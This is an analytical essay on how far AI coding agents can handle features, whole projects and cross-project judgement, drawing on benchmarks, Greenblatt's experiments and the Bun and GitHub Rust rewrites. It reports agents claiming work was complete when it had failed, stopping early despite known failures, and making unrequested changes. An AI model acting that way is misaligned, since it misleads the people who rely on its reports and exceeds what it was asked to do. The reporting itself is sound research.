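The surrounding program matters as much as the size of the change. In a new appointment program with a few hundred lines of code, an agent can read everything before it adds an export button. Suppose instead that the dental firm's program is 15 years old. When a clinic deletes an appointment, the program keeps the record and marks it with status code 9, because an accountant once asked for a full history. The engineers all know to leave out records with code 9, but nobody has written this down, so the agent's export includes hundreds of deleted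 appointments and still passes every existing test. Adding the button requires tacit knowledge only in the older program. This kind of knowledge becomes more important at the third level.

The two repositories in METR's 2025 study had hundreds of contributors and strict standards for documentation and testing, and METR says agents may do better on projects that demand less. It also says its sample left out issues without good tests, which may be less clearly defined. The results could therefore be too pessimistic about small programs and too optimistic about old ones with poor tests.

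Requests also vary in how much they leave unstated. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and built FrontierCode to test them on shorter ones. If a user reports a fault in one part of a program and the same fault exists in a similar part, a thorough agent should fix both. *SWE-Gate* (2026) instead tests whether agents follow written engineering rules. Each task comes with a rule, a test for it, and an example of a patch that fixes the fault but breaks the rule. This makes some of a project's conventions easy to verify, but only after someone has noticed them and written them down.

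Even experts are inconsistent in judging what fits. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged, although they rated about 85% of all such patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Agents should therefore not be expected to satisfy every reviewer.

This level blends into the next when changes depend on each other. Cao cites the EvoClaw benchmark, on which agents' scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when they had to keep developing the same program.

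### Whether agents have reached the level

If the level requires only working code, agents have reached it for clearly described changes to well-tested open-source programs. SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence on its own because it has flawed tests and memorised answers. The best models solve about 70% of the tasks in DeepSWE, which is stronger evidence because those tasks are original.

If the change must also fit the program, agents probably meet the standard on many routine changes, especially when a person reviews the first attempt and asks for corrections. Judging by FrontierCode 2.0, they do not yet meet it reliably on their first attempt at difficult changes. There is too little evidence to tell whether they meet it in old programs with unwritten rules, because almost all of these benchmarks use public projects with good tests.

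The answer also depends on the pass mark, which the ladders rarely specify. With a pass mark of 50%, Claude Opus 5.5 has reached the level on FrontierCode 1.1, where it scores 54.6%, but not on version 2.0, where it scores 45.5%. A forecaster who needs a date for this level should therefore specify the benchmark, its version, the required score and whether the agent may revise its work after review.

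## The second level: carrying a whole project

An agent that reliably adds single features may still be unable to build a whole program. In a project, the changes depend on one another, and the agent has to choose them as well as make them. Agents have now completed some very large pieces of software, but in the best-documented cases the work was easy to check.

### What a project adds to a series of features

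When the dental firm from the earlier examples orders its billing system, somebody first has to split the work. The clinics ask for invoices and refunds, but they don't say how to divide the code or which part to build first. If the code is divided well, an agent can write the payment reminders without reading the refund code, and later changes to refunds won't break the reminders.

The parts also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the invoice code stores amounts in cents and the refund code reads them as dollars. Each part passes its own tests, but a clinic that refunds a $50 cleaning pays the patient $5,000.

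Plans change during the work. In the second month, the agent may discover that card payments take two days to arrive, so an invoice can be neither paid nor unpaid. It could add a special case everywhere the program checks whether an invoice is paid, or redesign the payment record. The redesign takes more work that week but probably saves time over the following year.

The agent also needs a record of what it has tried. If it spent a day finding out that a tax library rounds refunds incorrectly, it needs that result a month later, when the details have left its context window and the same library looks like the obvious choice.

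Most single-feature benchmarks don't measure how much an agent's early decisions hinder its later work. On SWE-bench, an agent's patch isn't used again after the grader runs the tests, whereas in a project the agent would start its next task from that patch.

### Whether projects divide cleanly

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, because what engineers learn from each task helps them with the others. When he finishes one part of a large program, he understands the whole slightly better and may have found a trick for testing similar code. He may also have a small doubt about the design, and after 20 more doubts from other parts of the project, he will decide to rethink it. If a separate agent does each part and the scaffold then discards its memory, the project loses all of this.

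Handover notes would save some of it, but an agent can write down only what it recognises as important. A small doubt may not become important until it is combined with others, long after the agent that noticed it has finished.

Newman also thinks large projects need skills that AI systems lacked when he wrote in late 2025. An engineer has to pick the few relevant details out of everything the project has produced ("context management"). An engineer who works on one program for a long time learns where its faults usually start ("continuous learning"). On a large project it also helps to study which methods are failing and change them ("metacognition"), whereas on a small one people can just do the work.

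One reader who researches language models replied that projects in that field typically last three or four months and are unusually easy to split into parts. If so, Newman's argument could be right about software engineering in general but be of little use for predicting when AI will automate AI research.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, takes a different view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. She observes that longer projects are easier to divide. An hour of debugging is hard to split between several people because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is also hard to divide, since the game logic and the graphics affect each other. In a month-long project, however, one person can build a shop's checkout while another builds its inventory panel. Teams nearly always divide projects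 that take several person-years, so Cotra suspects that most of these projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

If that is right, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide the work, worker agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent needed to understand the whole project. Human teams offer some support for this, because they finish very large projects even though nobody knows all of the project and engineers leave, taking what they learned with them. Agents are also cheaper and more patient than people, so they could document their work far more thoroughly.

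Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work. Even on projects with careful records, people benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that tickets don't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this sense to carry it out might itself take two months. That is about 330 working hours, roughly four times the 80 hours each worker agent has to manage, so the manager agents would need to be much more capable than the workers. She still thinks the approach could succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

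Newman and Cotra both accept that some learning carries over from one task to another. They disagree about how much of it agents can do without or write down, and the answer probably varies by project.

### How agents complete very large tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt's experiments suggest that easy-to-run checks can make up for many of an agent's weaknesses. He reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) that agents have completed programming tasks that would take people months or years. One was a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own.

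Agents first turn the specification into a set of tests and write a rough version of the program. They then run the tests, fix what fails and repeat, for days if necessary. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misreading of the specification is less likely to spoil the whole project. This loop of testing and fixing works best when it is clear from a failing test what to fix, small fixes add up to a finished program, and the tests need few resources to run. Greenblatt adds that AI companies can use the same automatic checks to train their models, which improves performance on these tasks.

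A simplified calculation shows how much testing and repair can matter. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent makes a mistake in 1% of them. Without checks, it completes the project 37% of the time. If it uses tests to find and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the completion rate rises to about 90%. Greenblatt therefore expects agents that can notice and correct their mistakes to progress quickly to much longer tasks of this kind.

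His estimates depend heavily on how reliable the agent has to be. In March 2026, he estimated that publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. For 90% reliability, he expected a time horizon closer to hours or days.

The gap can be this wide because a 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. An agent may finish one project on every attempt and never finish another, perhaps because the second contains a fault that the agent's tests can't reveal. By Cotra's figures, METR's tasks included 19 that METR thought would take a person over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, usually given six attempts at each, solved 14 of them at least once but only four every time. A company that can try ten projects and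 keep the five successes would care about the 50% figure, but the dental firm should care more about the 90% figure because it needs one particular billing system to work.

Greenblatt also ran agents on two software projects that he thought would take three to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents then did what he judged to be three to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to a commercial product or surpassed it in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. On these estimates, the agents did at most a third of the work either project required (12 months out of three person-years).

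The code was low quality, although Greenblatt has since developed methods that he believes would have made most of it acceptable. The agents also prioritized poorly and tended to stop too early, so he had to remind them to continue and to clean up their code. He does not name either project, so others cannot check his estimates. The two rewrites below are better documented.

### Two rewrites that started from a working program

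Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner wanted to change languages because Bun kept crashing or leaking memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

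Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a translation guide. Agents then wrote a second guide on how long the program must keep each piece of data in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

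None of the code worked at first. The agents repaired it until it compiled, then until basic commands ran, and then until it passed Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

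The port supports Cotra's picture of many workers with shared records, since no single agent had to understand all of Bun. But the agents did not have to divide the project themselves, because Bun's developers had already split it into files and Sumner decided to keep that structure. He also decided to translate everything at once, based on an earlier port he had done by hand.

Lessons from the subtasks did shape the rest of the project, as Newman says they must in large projects, but much of this depended on Sumner. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began using version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so he had Claude forbid those commands. Later, agents wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject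 any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

GitHub's rewrite was larger and slower than Sumner's. It moved the software that runs the company's Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced the old code in stages, through 128 pull requests, and linked the old and new parts so it could keep releasing updates. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but the project also relied on automated tests and human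 review.

In both cases, the old program showed the agents what to build. A written description of new software always leaves questions open, such as what should happen when a file name contains an unusual character. An engineer porting a program can run the old version and see. The old program also provides a test, because the new one should give the same output for the same input. Bun's tests were especially useful because its developers had written them in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. The tests made over a million separate checks.

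The dental firm would have the same advantage if it moved its current billing system to a new language. It could run ten years of old invoices through both versions and investigate every difference. A billing system with new rules would have no such record to match.

An existing program is still an imperfect check. Sumner knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, and his team has fixed them all. One agent used a temporary number for the size of a storage block and left a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. Nobody did, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. This was a failure to keep track of unfinished work, and neither the million-plus checks nor the two reviewers for every file caught it.

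### Agents that build on their own code

Benchmarks measure project work more systematically than individual success stories do, but many cover only part of it. NL2Repo asks an agent to build a complete repository from a description in ordinary language. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists NL2Repo scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models score about 96% on SWE-bench Verified, so models with similar results on single changes can differ widely in building whole programs. Another benchmark, *SWE-EVO* (2025), uses all the changes between two releases of an open-source project as one task. Both benchmarks end the task when the agent delivers its code, so the agent never has to extend its own design.

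Other benchmarks make agents continue from their earlier work. The EvoClaw scores mentioned above, which Cao cites, come from one of these. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the original paper, now uses a different name for the benchmark. The benchmark consists of 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. Each milestone is a coherent piece of development that changes about 27 files on average.

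Deng and colleagues tested agents in two settings. In the isolated setting, an agent started each milestone from the real project's code, with all earlier milestones correctly implemented. In the continuous setting, it started from the code it had built so far. The milestones and their written requirements were the same in both settings, so the comparison measures the effect of the agent's own earlier work.

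Cao describes the scores of over 80% and at most 38% as success rates, but both give credit for partial progress. The score combines the share of required tests that the agent makes pass with the share of tests it fixes, rather than breaks, among all those whose results it changes. An agent that makes 12 of 16 required tests pass but breaks 12 others still scores about 60%. The best score with partial credit was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Under the stricter rule that every test must pass, the best result was 13.37%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

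The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke more and more existing ones, and the faults carried over into later milestones. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. Cao attributes the general drop to four causes: loss of context, spreading errors, neglect of long-term costs and weak testing. The results are direct evidence for spreading errors, but they do not measure how much each of the other causes contributed.

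All of those models date from early 2026 or before. The November 2026 benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes much newer models and longer tasks. It has 69 tasks, each with five to 15 steps. In one, an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each step has a budget of two to four hours, and an agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps but solving only 18.5% of tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, which also came out in November.

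Accumulating errors may not fully explain the low solve rate. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This gap could also arise because some tasks are harder throughout, or because a weak model is likely to fail two steps in a row even if the second starts from perfect code. If each of Claude Opus 5.5's steps had been an independent attempt with a 56.8% chance of success, it would have solved only about 1% of eight-step tasks. Its actual solve rate was 18.5%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks or runs. Many runs also failed before many errors could accumulate. In the first fifth of a task, only 54.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the steps in isolation, as Deng and colleagues did with their milestones, so the size of the accumulation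 effect in newer models is unknown.

The results also differ by type of work:

| Type of task | What the agent starts with | Solve rate, all nine models | Best model's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | A slow but correct version | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| Moving a program to newer frameworks | The old program | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Adding the features of later releases | Usually a specification, sometimes an earlier release | 5.1% | 12.5% |
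| Upgrading to new versions of a standard | A specification and usually sample tests | 2.9% | 8.8% |

Agents did better on the two types of task where they could compare their work with a program that already behaved correctly. This fits the explanation for the Bun and GitHub rewrites, but it is not a clean test, because the other tasks often start from nothing and their first step alone can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Most attempts failed even when agents had a program to compare against.

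Failing agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with over an hour left. Greenblatt also saw agents stop early in his own projects. Agents often relied on tests they had written themselves, which repeated their misreadings of the specification. Successful runs of the same steps more often used an independent check. In one migration task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade, which changed how the program handled two web requests. One agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and reversed the upgrade. The other did not, and failed.

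*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a repository can evolve while the agent working on it stays the same, so keeping the same code from task to task does not require the agent to learn. If a future agent did well on these benchmarks while retaining only the code and written notes, that would count against Newman's claim that large projects require continuous learning. The current results are consistent with his claim but do not prove it, because agents also fail for simpler reasons, such as stopping too soon.

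### Projects with a cheap check and projects without

The whole-project level therefore splits in two, according to whether agents have a trustworthy, easy-to-run check on their work. Agents have completed projects worth several person-years of work when they had such a check. No comparable success is on record without one, and agents fail most multi-step tasks on benchmarks that hide the final tests.

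This also helps settle part of the dispute between Newman and Cotra. A good test preserves some of what an agent learned, even after the scaffold has discarded the agent's memory. If one agent discovers that refunds fail across the end of a tax year, fixes the problem and adds a test for it, any later agent that breaks those refunds again will see the test fail. Work with thorough tests should therefore be easier to divide, as Cotra suggests. But it is hard to capture a growing suspicion that the whole design is wrong in a test, so Newman's argument still holds for projects that need a new design.

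For projects whose results are easy to check, the main uncertainty is how reliably agents succeed. Sumner and GitHub reported projects that succeeded, but nobody has published how often similar attempts fail. Both had engineers supervising the work and existing programs to copy. The evidence is weaker for new programs, where agents have to write the tests from a specification. Greenblatt's two projects suggest that agents can do months of useful work without finishing.

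An easy check is also not enough when progress depends on new ideas. Greenblatt gave his agents a hard AI research task that was easy to check, which was to improve something experts had already optimised. The agents made a few days' to slightly over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments, because they were poor at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Much less is known about projects that are hard to check, partly because benchmarks need automatic graders. Deng and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues could test agents only on work with clear requirements and tests, even if the agents could not see all of the tests. Nobody can write an equivalent test for whether a billing system will still be easy to change in three years. As a rough indication, Greenblatt's agents completed pieces of fairly straightforward AI safety research that would take a person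 between a day and a few weeks, and their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He also estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check tasks that need no new ideas, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies.

Greenblatt divides tasks into those that agents can check themselves, those that only an outside grader can check easily, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops most when agents can no longer check their own work. If he is right, the low scores on benchmarks with hidden tests are a reasonable guide to how agents would do on projects that are hard for anyone to check, though they would probably do somewhat worse.

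## The third level: judgement carried from one project to the next

When Ryan Greenblatt gave agents research tasks that were hard to check, their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. AI systems are much better at some kinds of judgement than others. The best models now match or beat human experts at choosing experiments for a problem that someone else has defined. Coding agents gain much less from records of their own earlier work, which sometimes make them perform worse.

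### Four abilities within domain intuition

Cross-project judgement, or domain intuition, includes at least four abilities that researchers could test separately. One is spotting the common cause of many separate faults. Suppose the dental firm's clinics report in one month that a reminder arrived an hour late, an invoice had the wrong date and an appointment appeared twice. An engineer could fix each fault where it occurs, but one who has seen similar faults before may suspect that the program stores times without a time zone, and may remove all three with one change. To test this ability, researchers could give an agent old fault reports from a program whose engineers later found the common cause. They should include some months of unrelated faults, because an agent that sees common causes where there are none would waste a lot of work.

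Another ability is predicting which designs will fail, as in the warning against overwriting each clinic's balance. A tester could collect designs that teams built, hide what happened to them, and ask the agent how likely each was to cause serious trouble within two years. The scoring would have to penalise false alarms, since an agent that warned against everything would catch every failure.

An engineer with good judgement also chooses well what to build or investigate. These choices are hard to grade. If the dental firm can afford only one of online booking, insurance claims and faster reports, it will never learn how the other two would have turned out. AI researchers can often run every candidate experiment, so most tests of this ability come from their field.

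Finally, an engineer has to know which lessons from an earlier project apply to a new one. Suppose the firm's first billing system collected card payments in one batch each night because its bank charged a fee for every connection. The competitor that the firm bought uses a bank with no such fee, so the lesson about batching payments doesn't apply there, even though the payment code looks much the same. Researchers can test this ability by giving two copies of an agent the same new task and letting only one use records of earlier work. An agent could acquire the other three abilities from training data alone, but this one requires a history of earlier projects.

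### What Scalyr needed that Writely did not teach

In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman compares two of his projects that called for these abilities to very different degrees. Writely, the first version of Google Docs, took about one person-year. Scalyr, which analysed records from complex web applications to find out what had gone wrong, took about 100 person-years.

Writely was hard to build because Newman had to work out how to combine changes when several people edited the same document. But he and his two colleagues could put off many problems without worrying about the long-term effects of their decisions. Scalyr ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one by one would have been unsustainable. Newman drew on years of debugging, and further years with Scalyr's own system, to find a single change that removed a whole category of faults. He also needed a sense of which changes would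 be safe and manageable.

Scalyr's engineers also had to predict where problems would appear. Each search spread across thousands of servers and had to return a combined result in a fraction of a second, and a seemingly minor change to the code could slow it down. Recording everything would have produced too much data to manage, so the engineers had to judge which few points in the system to watch.

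Scalyr had to choose what to build halfway through, when its largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. It then spent several years extending that advantage. Newman lists the skills this took, including finding the assumptions the plan depended on and testing them early.

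He adds that habits that worked on Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr. Experience from one project can therefore harm the next, unless the engineer can tell which parts still apply.

Newman's comparison is one engineer's recollection, and the two projects differed in size and length as well as in how experienced he was, so it can't show how much each difference mattered. Some of what he describes belongs to the whole-project level. He became familiar with Scalyr's servers at Scalyr, and an agent with good notes on a single project might become equally familiar with it. The lessons he brought from large projects at Google are a clearer case of judgement carried between projects.

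### The context a senior engineer builds up

Edward Yang (ezyang) uses the example of a calculator to explain the judgement an assistant lacks. If a user asked for a calculator and the agent added a test suite, a crash reporter and telemetry (code that reports how people use the program), the result would look absurd. But if the team planned to release the calculator to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Telemetry could suit a company's internal tool but would be inappropriate in an open-source calculator that runs only on the user's computer. The request might be worded the same way each time, but a senior engineer works out what the situation requires and raises it even if nobody asked.

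Yang expects someone hired to lead a large, multi-year project to start by reading code and documents, talking to colleagues, following the engineers who are on call and doing a few small tasks. He sees three ways for a model to get the same context. A person could write it all into the prompt, but would have to do so again for every project. A reusable prompt could tell the model how to gather the context, but the model might need to talk to people to get it, and general advice is less useful than specific advice. Or the model could learn on the job, as engineers do, but it would have to wait as long as they do to see the results of its decisions.

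Users may not want this behaviour, either. Yang points out that people would be surprised if a coding agent asked about partner teams or the company's priorities for the next six months. An agent that shows no judgement may be doing what its user asked, so a fair test has to make clear to the agent that it may question the task.

Most of the context in Yang's account is knowledge of one company and one program. An experienced engineer who changes jobs leaves much of that knowledge behind but still knows which questions to ask at the new company. An agent would need to carry that ability from one project to the next.

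### Where an AI system can keep its experience

A model gets most of its knowledge from training, which ends before anyone uses the model. In training it learns published lessons from an enormous number of programs, but not lessons that are private, recent or unwritten. For example, it doesn't learn why the dental firm's program marks deleted appointments with status code 9.

A scaffold can also put records of earlier work directly into the model's context window. This loses no detail and needs no further training, but the window is limited and longer records take more compute to process. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that this simple method outperformed dedicated memory systems on tasks from several fields. Agents still often relied too heavily on what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned.

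Written memory files take up less space. The agent or a separate program writes notes after each task, and the scaffold later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. But, like handover notes within a project, these notes may leave out something that turns out to matter. The scaffold may also retrieve a note because it resembles the new task, even though its lesson doesn't apply.

Finally, developers can keep training the model on its own experience, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training substantially damages older abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to research from 1989. But in *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) report that on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over to later situations better than records in the context window and caused less forgetting.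 This is only one task, so it is little evidence for software projects.

Keeping the weights fixed does not entirely remove the danger. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own scaffold in response to experience. An agent whose scaffold has adapted to adding features may then do worse at fixing issues.

Weight updates could also teach a model to use its other memories better. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can improve how agents use the experience they keep. But the method relies on results that a computer can verify. The results of choosing a billing design may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have affected them.

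### Experiments with notes from earlier work

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of memory in coding agents. The researchers ran Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Before each task, the agent worked through 3 to 35 earlier tasks from the same repository, and a memory system turned its work into notes. The researchers first had to stop the agent from looking up answers. Without notes, it solved 93% of the tasks with unrestricted web access and 73% after they blocked sources that might reveal the fix.

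On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, the best memory system raised its success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the average across five systems fell slightly, from 94.0% without notes to 93.3% with the longest histories. The overall changes are small partly because the notes helped in some runs and hurt in others. Adding unrelated tasks to the history didn't much change how often the notes helped, but it tended to make them hurt more.

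Chen and colleagues then inspected failures on tasks that the agent had solved every time without notes. In 115 of these runs, the notes had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, in many cases after finding the right file. In other runs, it adopted a solution whose assumptions did not fit, or kept to its plan despite conflicting evidence. An agent that copied the overnight payment batch into the competitor's billing system would make this kind of mistake.

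They also tried giving the agent complete records of its earlier work instead of notes. The agent needed about 34% fewer steps than with no history, apparently because the records include failed attempts and test results, which notes tend to leave out. But with the longest histories, it had to process at least five times as much input, and its success rate on the difficult tasks reached only 39.6%.

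*VibeMemBench* (2026) illustrates that poor notes are only part of the problem. Its 111 tasks come from 90 repositories, and its builders kept a task only if a lesson from earlier work in the same repository had helped a reference model. When they gave the same lessons to five other models, four improved by between 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points and one did not change, but the confidence intervals for all five included zero. They then let four existing memory systems choose the lessons for three of the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did no better than it had without memory.

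Retrieving notes more selectively can help. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a code-repair experiment in which an agent stored lessons by type of task and retrieved them only for tasks of that type. Its average performance was 0.816, compared with 0.713 for an agent with one shared memory. In a larger set of runs, it scored 0.063 higher than the agent with shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than not updating memory at all.

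*MemDev-Bench* and *VibeMemBench* draw on earlier work in the same repository, so they test memory within a project more than judgement carried between projects. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) comes closer, because it gives coding agents notes from other kinds of programming task. The notes improved results on average, and those containing general insights helped more than other kinds. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer models may benefit less.

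Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether five agents learned from one machine-learning problem to the next. Each agent worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, and the other started afresh on each problem.

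For all five agents, the copies with a history found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with a substantial gain, of 7.6 points. The other four agents' scores changed by less than one point in either direction, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with its history. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

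Qin and colleagues attributed the faster progress to agents reaching a first working solution sooner or starting from a better one. They found no general improvement in how the agents searched after that. In some runs, an agent kept using a weaker kind of model because of a lesson from an earlier problem. Reusing a working procedure saves time, but judgement also requires checking whether the procedure suits the new problem.

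### Tests of research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test from P-Zero Research, measures part of this skill separately from programming ability. Each model described experiments in words, and the same coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out and reported the results. The model then used the results to choose the next experiment.

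The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. They remain secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused example. The goal is to select 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a short piece of text) from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts new text as well as possible. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, but without AI help in planning or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

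The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score and the time the expert took to reach that score. The performance multiplier compares only final scores, with a deliberately weak solution counting as zero.

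| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |

The reported parity between Claude Opus 5 and human experts is based on the model's multiplier of 1.29. The interval around that figure includes 1, so the model could be somewhat better or worse than the best expert attempts. At the medium reasoning setting rather than the maximum, its multiplier was 0.97. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because it sets the average of a model's six attempts against the best human attempt.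 An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models' advantage is mostly speed, since even Opus 5.5's final scores are only slightly better than the experts'. How fast progress seems also depends on the measure. Compute multipliers doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. Performance multipliers have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

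Every task provides a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method in versions of four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The human baseline came from experts who could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who could not.

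The experiments were mostly adaptations of known methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. But the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance between identical runs, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

*TasteVal* also offers a rare measurement of how well models predict experimental results. Models were given 1,173 proposed experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same attempts, and had to forecast each new score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, while random variation alone would produce an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

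Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether models choose worthwhile problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents. Each time, it proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted their outcomes, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

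A panel of AI models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' top choices matched the panel's favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they were better than the experiments the agents had written down first. Judged by the AI panel, the agents were therefore better at producing worthwhile ideas than at choosing among them.

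Other studies judge ideas against human choices. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Some of the models were small or old, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, so the result may not hold for the best models. Scoring ideas by their agreement with other researchers could also favour those that follow fashion, but human reviewers who did not know the source gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no human counterpart.

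Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from cases where experienced AI safety researchers agreed on which proposals were better. According to Kanke's summary, AI judges did little better than chance.

### Whether reading can replace experience

Language models have read about more software projects than any engineer could work on, so they may already have some of the judgement of the third level while still failing parts of the second. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to be an example. It outperformed the best experts on *TasteVal* but solved only 18.5% of Zeng and colleagues' multi-step programming tasks. The two results are only loosely comparable, because *TasteVal* covers AI research and leaves the programming to another agent.

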